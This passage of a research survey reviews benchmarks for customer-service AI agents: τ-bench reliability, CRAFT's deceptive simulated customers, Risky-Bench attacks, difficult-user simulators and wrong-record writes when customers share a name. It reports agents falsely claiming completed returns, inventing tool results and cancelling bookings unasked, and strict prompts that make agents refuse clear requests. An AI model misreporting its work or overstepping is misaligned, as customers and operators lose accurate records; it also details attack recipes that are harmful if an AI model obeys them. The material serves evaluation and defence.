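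Zhu and colleagues recommend that an answer key include every state that a successful agent could reach. This is hard for a database with thousands of records. The telephone tasks avoid the problem by checking conditions instead of comparing databases, so any sequence of repairs passes if the phone ends up connected. But this check doesn't detect side effects. An agent that restored John Smith's signal and also changed his contract would pass, whereas a comparison of the full database would catch the change. When other people rely on the records, missing an unwanted change is more serious than failing a successful agent. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking the parts of the state that should have stayed the same.

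### Scores in 2026

Because the tasks have changed, a score means little without the benchmark version. The 2024 figures come from the original, uncorrected tasks, and the GPT-4.1 figures come from τ²-bench. Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen* reports that Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, scored 86.8% on the retail tasks of τ³-bench after extra training, up 8.9 points. The share of separate test tasks on which it consulted a knowledge base before its first write rose from 49.6% to 81.5%. Toloka sells the training data and ran the tests itself, from 25 September to 5 October 2026.

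The 86.8% is the average success rate on a single try. If every task had exactly this success rate, pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, would be 32%. If the model instead always passed some tasks and never passed the others, pass^8 would also be 86.8%. The true pass^8 lies between these two figures, which is a wide range for a shop deciding whether to let the model issue refunds.

Performance also depends on whether the customer types or speaks. *τ-Voice* (2026) adapts 278 retail, airline and telephone tasks to live speech. With background noise and varied accents, voice agents succeeded on at most 38% of tasks and kept 30–45% of the capability of text agents. In May 2026 Barres wrote that voice agents had, in about eight months, closed most of the gap to text models that don't use extended reasoning.

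### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues addressed this question with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 clean airline tasks and GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tool faults, which they injected with a probability of 20%. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

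- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and consume similar resources.
- **Robustness** compares accuracy under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions with accuracy under normal conditions.
- **Predictability** covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and a combined score for both.
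- **Safety** covers how often the agent violates a constraint and how severe the violations are.

The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of gains in capability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Models tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in varying order, and outcomes remained inconsistent even for the newest models. Most models handled the injected faults well, but many still failed when the researchers reworded a request.

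The conclusion depends partly on how they define consistency. For a task with success rate p, the outcome measure is (2p − 1)², which rewards regular failure as much as regular success:

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | about 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

When a model's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, it becomes more useful but less consistent, while a rise from 50% to 90% improves the results in every column. Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, so those measures can improve slowly while pass^8 rises a lot. Consistent failure is of some use to an operator, who can plan for it, but a customer whose refund always fails is unlikely to call the agent reliable.

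The overall score also leaves out safety, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare but severe violations. Safety is arguably the most relevant of the four groups for an agent that writes to a shared database. On the airline tasks, a language model read the full record of each run and checked for unauthorised changes, incorrect amounts, missing identity checks and circumvention of the policy. This can find violations that don't show in the final database, though the judging model may be wrong. The newest models had far fewer violations than earlier ones. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

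### One conversation at a time

Every run of τ-bench or τ²-bench involves one agent and one customer, and only one of them acts at a time. While Sophia decides whether to book, no other passenger can take the last seats and no program can raise the fare. An agent that checks the fare again just before booking is therefore no safer than one that checked it ten messages earlier, and it earns no extra credit. Even in τ²-bench, where the customer can change the phone's state, the customer is instructed to use a tool only when the agent asks.

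τ³-bench mainly adds banking tasks, live speech and corrections to existing tasks. None of these puts a second customer into the same database. That would require a different kind of answer key, because the right result can depend on who finishes first. For the restaurant with room for 40 guests, the grading code would have to reject a total of 44 but accept either 38 or 36, since the correct total depends on which party booked first.

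## CRAFT: simulated customers who lie to the agent

Some of τ-bench's simulated customers want things that the policy forbids, but most of them ask openly. A real customer with money at stake may lie. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) introduces CRAFT, an attacking system whose simulated customers know the operator's rules and invent facts to get around them. CRAFT's set of test cases is called τ-break.

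### A customer who wants one forbidden change

The attacker in these tests is a customer who wants a particular benefit, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. He can only type messages into the chat, and he gains nothing by merely confusing the agent.

An agent can therefore fail at its task without the attacker succeeding. Suppose the customer asks for a forbidden cancellation and the agent agrees, but it calls the wrong tool and alters the booking instead. The database is now wrong, so the run would fail on τ-bench, but the customer has no refund. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action the customer wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which this happens, and it cannot be determined from a τ-bench score.

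### Four roles

CRAFT divides the customer's work among four roles, each played by a language model. The policy analyser reads the request and the full policy, and picks out the rules that would block the request. The deception planner invents a circumstance under which those rules would allow it. The avoidance advisor lists facts that the customer should not mention because they would lead to a refusal. The dialogue executor then talks to the agent for up to 30 turns, following this advice and adapting to the agent's replies.

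For example, suppose a passenger on the cheapest fare wants to cancel because her plans changed. She might claim to have insurance and a medical reason, and not mention her fare or the change of plans. The booking record shows whether she has insurance, so the lie works only if the agent doesn't check the record or ignores it.

CRAFT plans once per task and uses the same plan for every attempt, so the attacker does not learn from a refusal, whereas a determined fraudster would. But CRAFT has the operator's complete policy, and a real customer may know only part of it.

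### Turning τ-bench into a security test

To grade attacks, the researchers needed a list of forbidden actions for each task. For the airline, they produced one by taking the policy away. An agent based on GPT-4o, with instructions to do whatever the customer asked, worked through all 50 airline tasks. They then removed every action that also appeared in τ-bench's answer key:

candidate violations = actions taken without the policy − actions in the answer key

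An agent can also deviate from the key by making an ordinary mistake, so the researchers excluded read-only actions and checked the rest by hand. They found a real violation in 20 of the 50 tasks, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket or adding insurance after the purchase.

This method depends on the answer keys, some of which were wrong. Checking the list by hand would catch a permitted action that had ended up on it, but not a forbidden action that the key wrongly included, because the subtraction had already removed that action from the list.

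The shop's policy allowed most of the customers' requests, so there was little to attack. Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must ask for a secret token and verify it with a new tool before doing anything sensitive on the account. They reused 30 of the existing shop tasks and set the tool to return a failed verification every time, so the attacker could succeed only if the agent skipped the check or ignored its result.

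### How often the lies worked

The main results come from airline conversations in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both the customer and the agent.

| Customer's approach | Success on one try | At least one success in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| False claim that the policy has changed | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% | 65.0% |
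| Plain simulated customer | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

Each row covers 80 conversations, four for each of the 20 tasks. The plain customer used no strategy and still got the forbidden change in 34 conversations, so many of CRAFT's 56 successes probably needed no deception. The stock jailbreak, a widely known text meant to make a model drop its rules, did worse than the plain customer and may have made the agent more cautious.

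Removing only the deception planner lowered CRAFT's success rate to about 47%, close to the plain customer's rate. Removing only the policy analyser lowered it to 55%. Removing only the avoidance advisor lowered it to 67.5%, two fewer successful conversations than the full system. Nakash and colleagues describe omitting awkward facts as important for escaping detection, but the small effect of removing the avoidance advisor gives that claim little support. The false premise seems to have contributed most to CRAFT's success.

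The other four agents also ran on 2024 models. With GPT-4o still playing the customer, CRAFT's success rate ranged from 53.8% against DeepSeek-V3 to 80.0% against Qwen2.5. Lying made almost no difference against DeepSeek-V3, where the plain customer succeeded 52.5% of the time.

In the shop, the attack's success rate ranged from 2.5% against GPT-4o to 31.7% against Qwen2.5 on one try, and from 6.7% to 46.7% over four tries. These rates are probably lower than the airline's because the shop's new rule has one step and the tool gives an unambiguous answer, while an airline cancellation can depend on the fare, the insurance and the passenger's reason. Qwen2.5 went ahead in almost a third of conversations, even though no customer could have passed the check.

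### Reminders in the prompt

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences that change only the text the model receives. The first adds a statement that the policy outranks anything the customer writes. The second repeats the full policy before each of the agent's replies. The third repeats only the rules relevant to the request.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o agent | Average of five agents |
|---|---|---|
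| None | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| Policy outranks the customer | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Full policy repeated | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 36.2% | 51.5% |

Repeating the relevant rules roughly halved the success rate against GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but it did nothing for DeepSeek-V3. Over four tries, attacks on agents with this defence still succeeded on 76% of tasks on average, going by the results for each model. (The paper's text puts the figure above 80%.)

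The selective reminder also had an advantage it would lack in real use, because the researchers prepared a set of excerpts for each task in advance. An airline's software would have to identify the relevant rules from a conversation with someone who is lying about the circumstances.

A reminder repeats a rule but adds no facts. Even if the agent knows that only insured passengers may cancel, it still has to find out whether this passenger has insurance. The cancellation tool could look this up itself on every call. A similar check, comparing email addresses, would have stopped the Instagram resets.

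### One success is enough

A customer whose lie fails can close the chat and start again. Nakash and colleagues therefore use pass@k (at least one success in k tries), counting the attacker's successes instead of the agent's:

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of tries at a task and c is the number of successful attacks. With four tries per task, pass@4 is the share of tasks on which at least one try succeeded. CRAFT's 85% means 17 of 20 tasks.

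Operators need to know how likely the agent is to resist every time, which is 1 − pass@k. If an attack works 5% of the time, a test with one try per task would show the agent resisting 95% of attacks. Over 20 independent tries, however, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the attack could succeed on no more than about 0.26% of tries. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,200 test conversations without a successful attack. CRAFT used 80 for each pairing of models in the airline tests.

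Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed on 99% of tasks, but GPT-4o resisted all four on three of the 20 tasks. Some requests were evidently harder to win than others, at least for an attacker who kept to the same plan. People can change their story after a refusal and share the version that worked, as the Instagram attackers did on Telegram. An operator can limit attempts per account, but this helps less if an attacker can open new accounts.

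### Results from 2026

Later evidence comes from Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, who tested seven models from 2025 as agents for food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Their benchmark covers several ways of attacking an agent, including false tool results and tampering with its memory. In the tests closest to CRAFT, the attack comes only through the customer's messages. On 50 delivery tasks, the success rates of these attacks were:

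| Agent's model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 42% |

These figures average 20.3%, well below CRAFT's airline results, but the two tests count different things. In Risky-Bench, a language model reads the whole run and counts any attempted violation, even if the attempt fails, and people check its verdicts. Many of the violations leave bookings and payments unchanged, such as writing an abusive note to a restaurant or revealing the agent's own instructions. The comparison therefore cannot show whether newer agents resist lies better than GPT-4o did.

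Some of the travel cases resemble CRAFT's. Agents paid for an order from another person's account because the customer falsely claimed to have the right to use it. Across all the travel tasks with attacks by the customer, the attacks succeeded 22% of the time against Doubao-Seed-1.8 and 14% against Qwen-Plus.

Letting a model reason at length before acting lowered the success rate of customers' attacks on Kimi-K2 by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the setting, but raised it for Qwen-Plus by 14 to 30. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some models use the extra reasoning to examine a request and others use it to justify granting the request.

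Adding the relevant safety rules to the agent's prompt reduced the average on delivery tasks from 20.3% to 4.6%, a far larger effect than CRAFT's reminders had. One likely reason is that an agent can often recognise these violations from the request alone. A demand for an abusive message plainly breaks a rule on abuse, but an agent has to check the record to tell whether a claim about insurance is false. CRAFT's agents also had the full policy from the start, so the reminders gave them no new information.

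### Honest but difficult customers

Most customers aren't trying to cheat, but they can still be hard to serve. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines four kinds of difficult behaviour, based on marketing research and logs of real conversations with chatbots. Its simulated customers ask for services the agent cannot provide, wander into small talk, lose their temper over delays, or send messages that are very short or cut off halfway.

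To make sure that a failure was the agent's fault, the researchers divided each customer's goal into pieces of information and had a language model track which ones the customer had mentioned. If the customer tried to leave too early, the program made it supply the rest. They also discarded and reran any conversation in which the agent had not received everything it needed.

The study used 157 tasks from τ-bench and 89 from MultiWOZ, a collection of restaurant, hotel, taxi and train bookings, and again graded each run by the final database. Small talk reduced the success rate the most, by an average of 29% relative to normal across five models and both benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini, the most robust of the five, fell from 45.5% to 39.5% on τ-bench when customers digressed into small talk, and to 33.8% when they were also impatient. Impatience alone had almost no effect on it.

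Part of the loss comes from the test's limit of 30 steps per conversation. Customers complained when the agent ignored their small talk, and agents apologized repeatedly to angry customers, both of which used up steps. When customers asked for unavailable services, Qwen3-235B, one of the larger models, more often invented results for tool calls it had never made, which is more worrying for a shared database.

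Training can remove much of this weakness. Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative customers. It succeeded on 91.6% of tasks with cooperative customers but 61.2% with customers who asked for unavailable services. When they included difficult customers in the training data, these success rates rose to 93.5% and 85.7%.

### Searching for the hardest valid customer

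A fixed list of behaviours may miss the ones that a particular agent handles badly. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, October 2026) describes a simulator that searches for them. One component tracks the customer's goals, another plans the customer's next move, and a third writes the message. The search rewrites the planner's instructions, tries the new versions in conversation with the agent, and keeps those with the best scores. It uses 20 conversations per task.

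The score rises as the agent completes less of the task. An invalid conversation lowers the score by 5 points, and since the agent's work can change it by at most 1, any valid conversation scores higher than any invalid one. For a conversation to be valid, the customer must supply all the necessary information, sound natural, stay consistent and keep pursuing the original goal, as judged by language models. When two people reviewed 100 conversations, their agreement with the automated verdict on overall validity was 0.68 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge tended to be stricter than the two reviewers about missing information.

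Sharma and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded four times in a row (pass^4) on 50 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench:

| Agent's model | Retail, standard customer | Retail, hardest found | Airline, standard customer | Airline, hardest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.0% | 10.0% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32.0% | 0% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 7.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
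| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% | 11.2% | not tested | not tested |

Success on a single try fell less steeply. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on retail tasks, it dropped from 58.8% to 38.4%. All the agents ran at a low reasoning setting to save money, so the table probably understates what these models can do.

The results are for the worst customer the search found for each agent and task, and an average customer would do less harm. A customer who was hard for one agent wasn't necessarily hard for another. Customer instructions developed against GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash left GPT-5.6 Sol's retail score almost unchanged, at 26.4% and 30.4%. An operator looking for its own agent's weak points would therefore have to repeat the search with that agent.

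### A valid booking cancelled

In one MultiWOZ run, the customer asked an agent based on GPT-5.4 nano for a table for six at a Chinese restaurant in Cambridge, at noon on Sunday. The agent made the booking and gave a reference number. The customer also needed a train to London on Monday, but asked about a time after 16:45 that day without mentioning a train. The agent took this as a request to change the restaurant booking. It cancelled the Sunday table, booked one for Monday at 17:00 and said the update was complete. It then booked the group on the 17:00 train, which conflicted with the new restaurant booking.

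The policy would presumably have allowed this change if the customer had wanted it, so it counts as an unconfirmed write. The agent could have prevented it by asking which booking the customer meant. In a real restaurant, another party could have taken the Sunday table before anyone noticed the mistake.

In two retail runs, the agent falsely reported what it had done. In one, a customer chose a black leather chair to replace a broken one. GPT-5.4 nano confirmed the exchange, but its tool call exchanged the broken chair for another chair of the same model. In the other, Kimi K2.6 repeatedly assured a customer that it had submitted the return of a kettle and a keyboard, but it had only looked up the account and the order and had never called the tool for returns.

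### Do simulated customers resemble real ones?

The simulated customer in the restaurant run did not object when the agent announced a new booking for Monday. A real person would probably have noticed, and the agent might then have recovered the Sunday table. The conversation shows a weakness in the agent, but it may exaggerate the harm.

Neither group compared its difficult simulated customers directly with real ones. Shim and colleagues asked nine people to choose between their simulator and a simpler one, and about 70% of the choices favoured theirs. In Sharma and colleagues' study, two reviewers applied a written definition of validity. These checks can identify implausible customers, but they do not measure how closely the rest match the people who contact an airline.

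Simulated customers could make an agent look better or worse than it is. Models trained as helpful assistants tend to play cooperative customers, which inflates the agent's score. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Naous and colleagues in which agents scored lower with a customer model trained on real users' messages. But customer models also make mistakes that no agent could overcome, as happened in τ²-bench.

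Attack success also depends on which model plays the customer. When Zheng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 as the customer in delivery tasks, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 38% against the GPT-4.1 agent and fell from 18% to 8% against Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4.1 overtook Doubao-Seed-1.8 as the most vulnerable agent, although Zheng and colleagues describe the changes as minor and the ranking as unchanged. In CRAFT's airline tests, the GPT-4o agent gave in 70.0% of the time when GPT-4o also played the liar and 42.5% of the time when the smaller GPT-4o-mini did.

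CRAFT's 70% applies only to conversations in which the customer is trying to obtain a forbidden change. None of these tests measures how many customers lie, so an airline would need its own records of attempted fraud to estimate its losses.

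## Two customers with the same name: acting on the wrong record

An honest customer can also cause a wrong write if her request fits more than one record. In the main example of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search tool returns one reservation and a field showing that there were two matches. If the agent cancels the reservation it can see, a different Sophia Silva may lose her flight. Locks, version checks and uniqueness constraints don't prevent this, because cancelling her reservation is an ordinary change to one row.

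An agent can choose the right tool and still act on the wrong record. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing a colleague or moving a meeting. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with four ordinary methods of tool use they acted on the wrong person, document or event in 24–26% of runs. Those methods required the models to act even when a request didn't identify a single record, so the result doesn't show how often agents guess when they are free to ask.

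### When an agent may act

A request to cancel "the reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits. The rule for such claims in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, called the look-or-ask standard, has a formal version:

the agent may act ⟺ for every claim φ: σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D

σ is the set of database states that could have produced what the agent has observed, and φ is the set of states in which the claim is true. The first condition, σ ⊆ φ, therefore means that the agent's observations establish the claim. Q contains the claims the agent has put to the user as open questions, and V contains those the user has then settled in favour of the action, for example by naming the reservation to cancel. The user can also authorise the action despite the doubt. D contains the claims the agent has disclosed to the user while the action can still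 be undone.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's reservation. If the search lists every match and returns one reservation, the agent may cancel it. If the search reports two matches, the agent has to open the other reservation or ask which one the user means. If the search returns only the first match, the agent can't tell whether the database has one Sophia Silva or two, so it has to ask every time, even when there is only one.

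This rule is strict because it requires the agent to ask however rare namesakes are. Other research on when agents should ask weighs the value of a question against the burden of asking it. The strictness seems reasonable for a permanent cancellation. If a change is easy to reverse, the third condition lets the agent act first and mention the doubt afterwards.

### Why a warning cannot replace a better lookup

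Suppose two databases are identical except that the second contains another Sophia Silva with her own reservation, and every read available to the agent returns the same results from both. Because the agent gets the same instruction and the same search results in each case, the probabilities of its moves are also the same until it either asks the user something or acts. An agent that cancels without asking 95% of the time when there is one reservation will therefore also do so 95% of the time when there are two.

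In practice, reads might return slightly different results, such as different reservation numbers. The paper proves a bound for this case:

|α₁ − α₂| ≤ TV

α₁ and α₂ are the probabilities of acting before asking with one record and with two. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability between the two cases for any set of possible transcripts. If it is 0.05, the rates of acting can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

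For the same reason, adding a warning to the prompt has limited benefit. Suppose a warning about namesakes reduces how often the agent acts from 95% to 40% when there are two reservations. If the agent still can't tell one reservation from two, the rate also falls to 40% when there is only one, and the agent delays many customers whose requests were clear. The same applies to a gate or a second model that reviews the conversation, unless it can make a database read that the agent could not. Li makes a similar argument about timeouts.

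### Showing, counting and listing

The researchers wrote 16 task templates across 14 domains. Each had a single request and gave the agent tools to search, open a record, and take one irreversible action. The system prompt gave only the agent's role. The researchers kept each request fixed and varied whether the search tool returned one record that fit it or two that fit equally well.

The researchers ran each agent 80 times for each combination of lookup and number of records, five times per template, and counted how often it took the action. Nobody answered the agent's questions, so any action was a guess when two records matched. They tested 36 earlier agents, running on open-weight and hosted models from many vendors, and separately tested three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

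| Matching records | Search result | Earlier agents that acted (pooled) | Newest models (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | First match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | First match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | First match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | First match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
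| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted much less often when they saw both records than when they saw one record and a count of the matches. Misunderstanding the count doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers separately asked the agents how many records matched, most answered correctly, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of the runs with a count. Several models mentioned the count in their reasoning in at least 85% of the runs in which they then acted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap in question answering, where models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it but usually answered it without asking for clarification.

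The agents could find the second record with one more search call. Earlier agents that opened it acted in 8% of runs, compared with 74% for those that didn't. Part of this difference may reflect the agents' general caution, because they chose whether to look. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. When there was only one record, it still acted almost every time.

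An operator can't count on agents to request more results. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) reports that coding agents in one collection of production logs never requested a second portion of a truncated tool response.

### Where the newest models still act

When the search result included a count of matches, all three of the newest models opened the second record in every run, and none of them acted. When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted about as often as when there was only one record. That search tool's description was similar to that of the tool that lists every match, so it would be unfair to call the models careless.

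Adding a note that other matches might exist made these models ask in most runs. The note appeared whether or not there was another match, and when only one record matched, the models acted in just 4–13% of runs. The note therefore prevented wrong cancellations, but also nearly all the correct ones. Most earlier agents ignored it.

The researchers also told 13 earlier agents that the action could be undone, and gave them a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search count included a second record, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of those runs. Being able to undo the action therefore encouraged agents to act without the disclosure the standard requires.

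### What a stricter prompt costs

The earlier agents became much more careful when the researchers added a passage to the system prompt telling them to do only what the user's words authorised. If several records matched, none matched, or a record contradicted the user, the agent was to explain what it had found and ask the user. In the condition with two records and a count, the pooled rate of acting fell from 54% to 9%.

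Only seven of the 36 agents used the passage selectively, acting on at least 80% of clear requests and much less often when there were two records. Six of these seven usually opened the second record. The passage made 16 other agents hold back in general, and they acted on at most 25% of clear requests. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, acted on 95% of clear requests without the passage and 5% with it. When the search showed only the first match, each agent's rate of acting differed by at most 9 percentage points between cases with one record and cases with two, as expected from the mathematical argument.

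Suresh Babu and Indukuri also tested two methods that blocked an action unless one record was clearly the best match. The agent never acted on the wrong record with either method, but task success fell from about 74% to 32% with one and 26% with the other. With the more permissive method, the agent failed to act in about 60% of runs even though the task had one correct record. They report that the agent asked no unnecessary questions with either method, but they measured this only on tasks with no ambiguity at all.

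### False claims about the record in hand

A user may also say something false about the record itself, as in a second set of 16 tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to delete a folder called "Q3 Drafts" and says it is empty, but the search result shows one item in it. The researchers compared these tasks with requests such as Sophia Silva's, both with and without the sentence "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva." The table shows how often agents acted, on average. The averages include only the earlier agents that usually acted when nothing was wrong (18 for the reservation type and 27 for the folder type).

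| Request | No second record, or folder empty | Second record or item counted | Second record or item listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation, no claim | 97% | 65% | 24% |
| Reservation, "there is only one" | 98% | 78% | 33% |
| Folder, no claim | 83% | 67% | 69% |
| Folder, "it is empty" | 95% | 28% | 29% |

When the user falsely said that the folder was empty, agents opened its contents about three times as often, and a count stopped them as effectively as a full listing. When the user said there was only one reservation, agents instead acted more often on average, although the increase was within noise across all 31 agents that did both sets of tasks. GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs with a count, but when the user said there was only one reservation, it opened the second record in 5% of runs and acted in 95%.

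One explanation is that earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but take the user's word about any other record unless they can see it. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of the averages, since the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject. Deleting the folder would also certainly go against the user's stated reason, whereas the first reservation might be the right one. To rule out some simpler explanations, the researchers put the count on the reservation itself and provided a separate tool to list the other matches, and the difference between counting and listing was still 34–40 points. The newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

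### A namesake in the τ-bench shop

When an agent in τ-bench's shop looks up a customer by name and postcode, the tool returns the first match. No two of the original customers share both, so the original tasks don't test what happens when two customers match. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 retail tasks. They placed this customer either before or after the genuine one in the database, which determined whose account the lookup returned.

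Thirteen earlier agents each attempted all 87 tasks, giving 1,131 conversations for each combination of lookup and placement. When the lookup returned the wrong customer, the agents nearly always read that profile and assumed it belonged to the person they were talking to. In about a quarter of conversations, they then changed the wrong account or used its payment method, usually without questioning whose account it was. The added account contained none of the orders the customer was asking about, which could have alerted the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, tested on 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account or used its payment method in 11 and 7 conversations, respectively.

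These rates apply only when two customers share a name and postcode and the wrong one comes first. The rate for earlier agents was about 12% when averaged over both placements. The study doesn't estimate how often such pairs occur in real shops.

Adding warnings helped only a little. Agents wrote to the wrong account without questioning it in 211 of the 1,131 conversations where the wrong customer came first. The stricter system prompt reduced this to 189, and a note that other customers might match reduced it to 178. Returning every matching customer reduced it to 19.

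For the two newest models, the researchers also combined the note with a policy sentence saying that such a lookup does not establish who the customer is. This stopped all writes, including those to the wrong account, because the customers didn't have the email address that would have identified them. In tests with only one matching customer, the same combination lowered the two models' completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

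### Looking up the street

Listing both customers prevents most wrong writes, but it exposes one customer's details to an agent that is talking to the other. The researchers therefore tried two further designs. The first listed both customers but hid part of each house number. The second, the street check, listed no candidates when several customers matched. It returned an error asking for the street, and returned an account only after the agent supplied a street address that matched one of them.

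In these tests, the simulated customer knew her street address and would give it if asked. A leak means the agent's messages to her included information found only in the other customer's profile or orders.

| Lookup | Wrong-account writes | Leaks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer in the database | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, wrong customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
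| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, house number partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The third and fourth rows average both placements. The leak figures exclude cases where the agent named only the other customer's street, which makes the design with partly hidden house numbers look better than it is. Agents read out both addresses so that the customer could choose, and so named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where the researchers could check.

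The street check's two zeros follow from its design, because a truthful customer's street can't unlock the other account. The effect on completed tasks is more informative. With the extra question, no agent's completion rate was more than 6 percentage points below its rate with one customer in the database. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from withholding the accounts and how much from telling the agent what to ask, because the researchers didn't test a lookup that lists every match and tells the agent to ask for the street.

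The agent's choice of question matters because the customer's answer may not distinguish the two accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote to the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about the account. In ten of these cases, the customer had given a reply that didn't distinguish the two customers. In the other four, the agent had called the account verified and the customer had told it to continue.

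A model played the customer in all of these conversations, and each combination of agent, task and conditions was tested in only one conversation. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, found that agents' success on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. When the researchers repeated part of the same-name test with a different customer model, agents still wrote to the wrong account without questioning it in 10–15% of conversations, and listing every match still prevented this.

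### How often real tools hide a match

To see whether real tools have the same flaw, the researchers had a language model classify the source code of 418 lookup tools from benchmarks, agent toolkits and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Among the toolkit and server tools that limit their results, 85 (40%) gave no sign that more records existed. In 73 of these, the underlying service did provide a sign, but the code connecting the service to the agent dropped it.

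Most of these tools would still show one other customer with the same name, because 79 of the 85 return at least ten records. Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned just the first of several matches, and three of those four belonged to benchmarks. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

Some commercial software uses first-match lookups. Okta's *Search Users* describes a search step for the customer-support system Zendesk whose "Single user" option returns the first match. Okta recommends this option for finding a specific user, which is when a namesake would matter most. If a developer built an agent's lookup on it, the agent would have no way to tell that it had the wrong person.

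A developer can fix this by making the lookup return all the matches, or at least a count of them, though a count is enough only for models that go on to open the other records. For a write that can't be undone, having the lookup's own code check an identifying detail is safer, as long as the customer knows the detail. The researchers didn't test customers who had forgotten their street or lied about it. Their street check gives access to anyone who knows the right name, postcode and street, all of which appear on an addressed envelope. The check can keep honest customers' accounts apart, but a shop would still need real authentication to keep out an impostor.

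## LIMBO: duplicate actions after a timeout

When a request to change a database times out, the agent can't tell which of several states the database is in. Resending the request may charge a customer twice, but giving up may mean the customer never gets the change. Li, at Microsoft, built the LIMBO benchmark, published in September 2026, to measure how often agents repeat actions in this situation and to determine whether the problem should be fixed in the model, the software that runs it or the tools.

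### What a timeout can hide

A write that times out may never have taken effect, may have succeeded without the reply arriving, or may still be in progress. The agent sees the same message in all three cases. A batch of writes can also stop halfway. Some networks also resend messages on their own and can deliver one request twice, in which case the agent sees an ordinary success.

| What happened to the write | What the agent sees | Safe recovery |
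|---|---|---|
| The service never executed it | Timeout or server error | Check, then resend |
| The service executed it, but the answer got lost | Timeout or server error | Check, then leave it alone |
| It is still in flight | Timeout | Resend with the same idempotency key, or wait and ask a person |
| The service executed part of a batch | Timeout | Check, then send only the missing items |
| The service executed it twice | Success | None afterwards; a key on the first request prevents it |

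### Six services and a ledger

LIMBO simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployments. Their rules follow those of real services. Billing accepts an idempotency key, but only one of the four social platforms does. A sent email can take two minutes to appear in a search of the Sent folder, and one of the social platforms offers no way to list posts.

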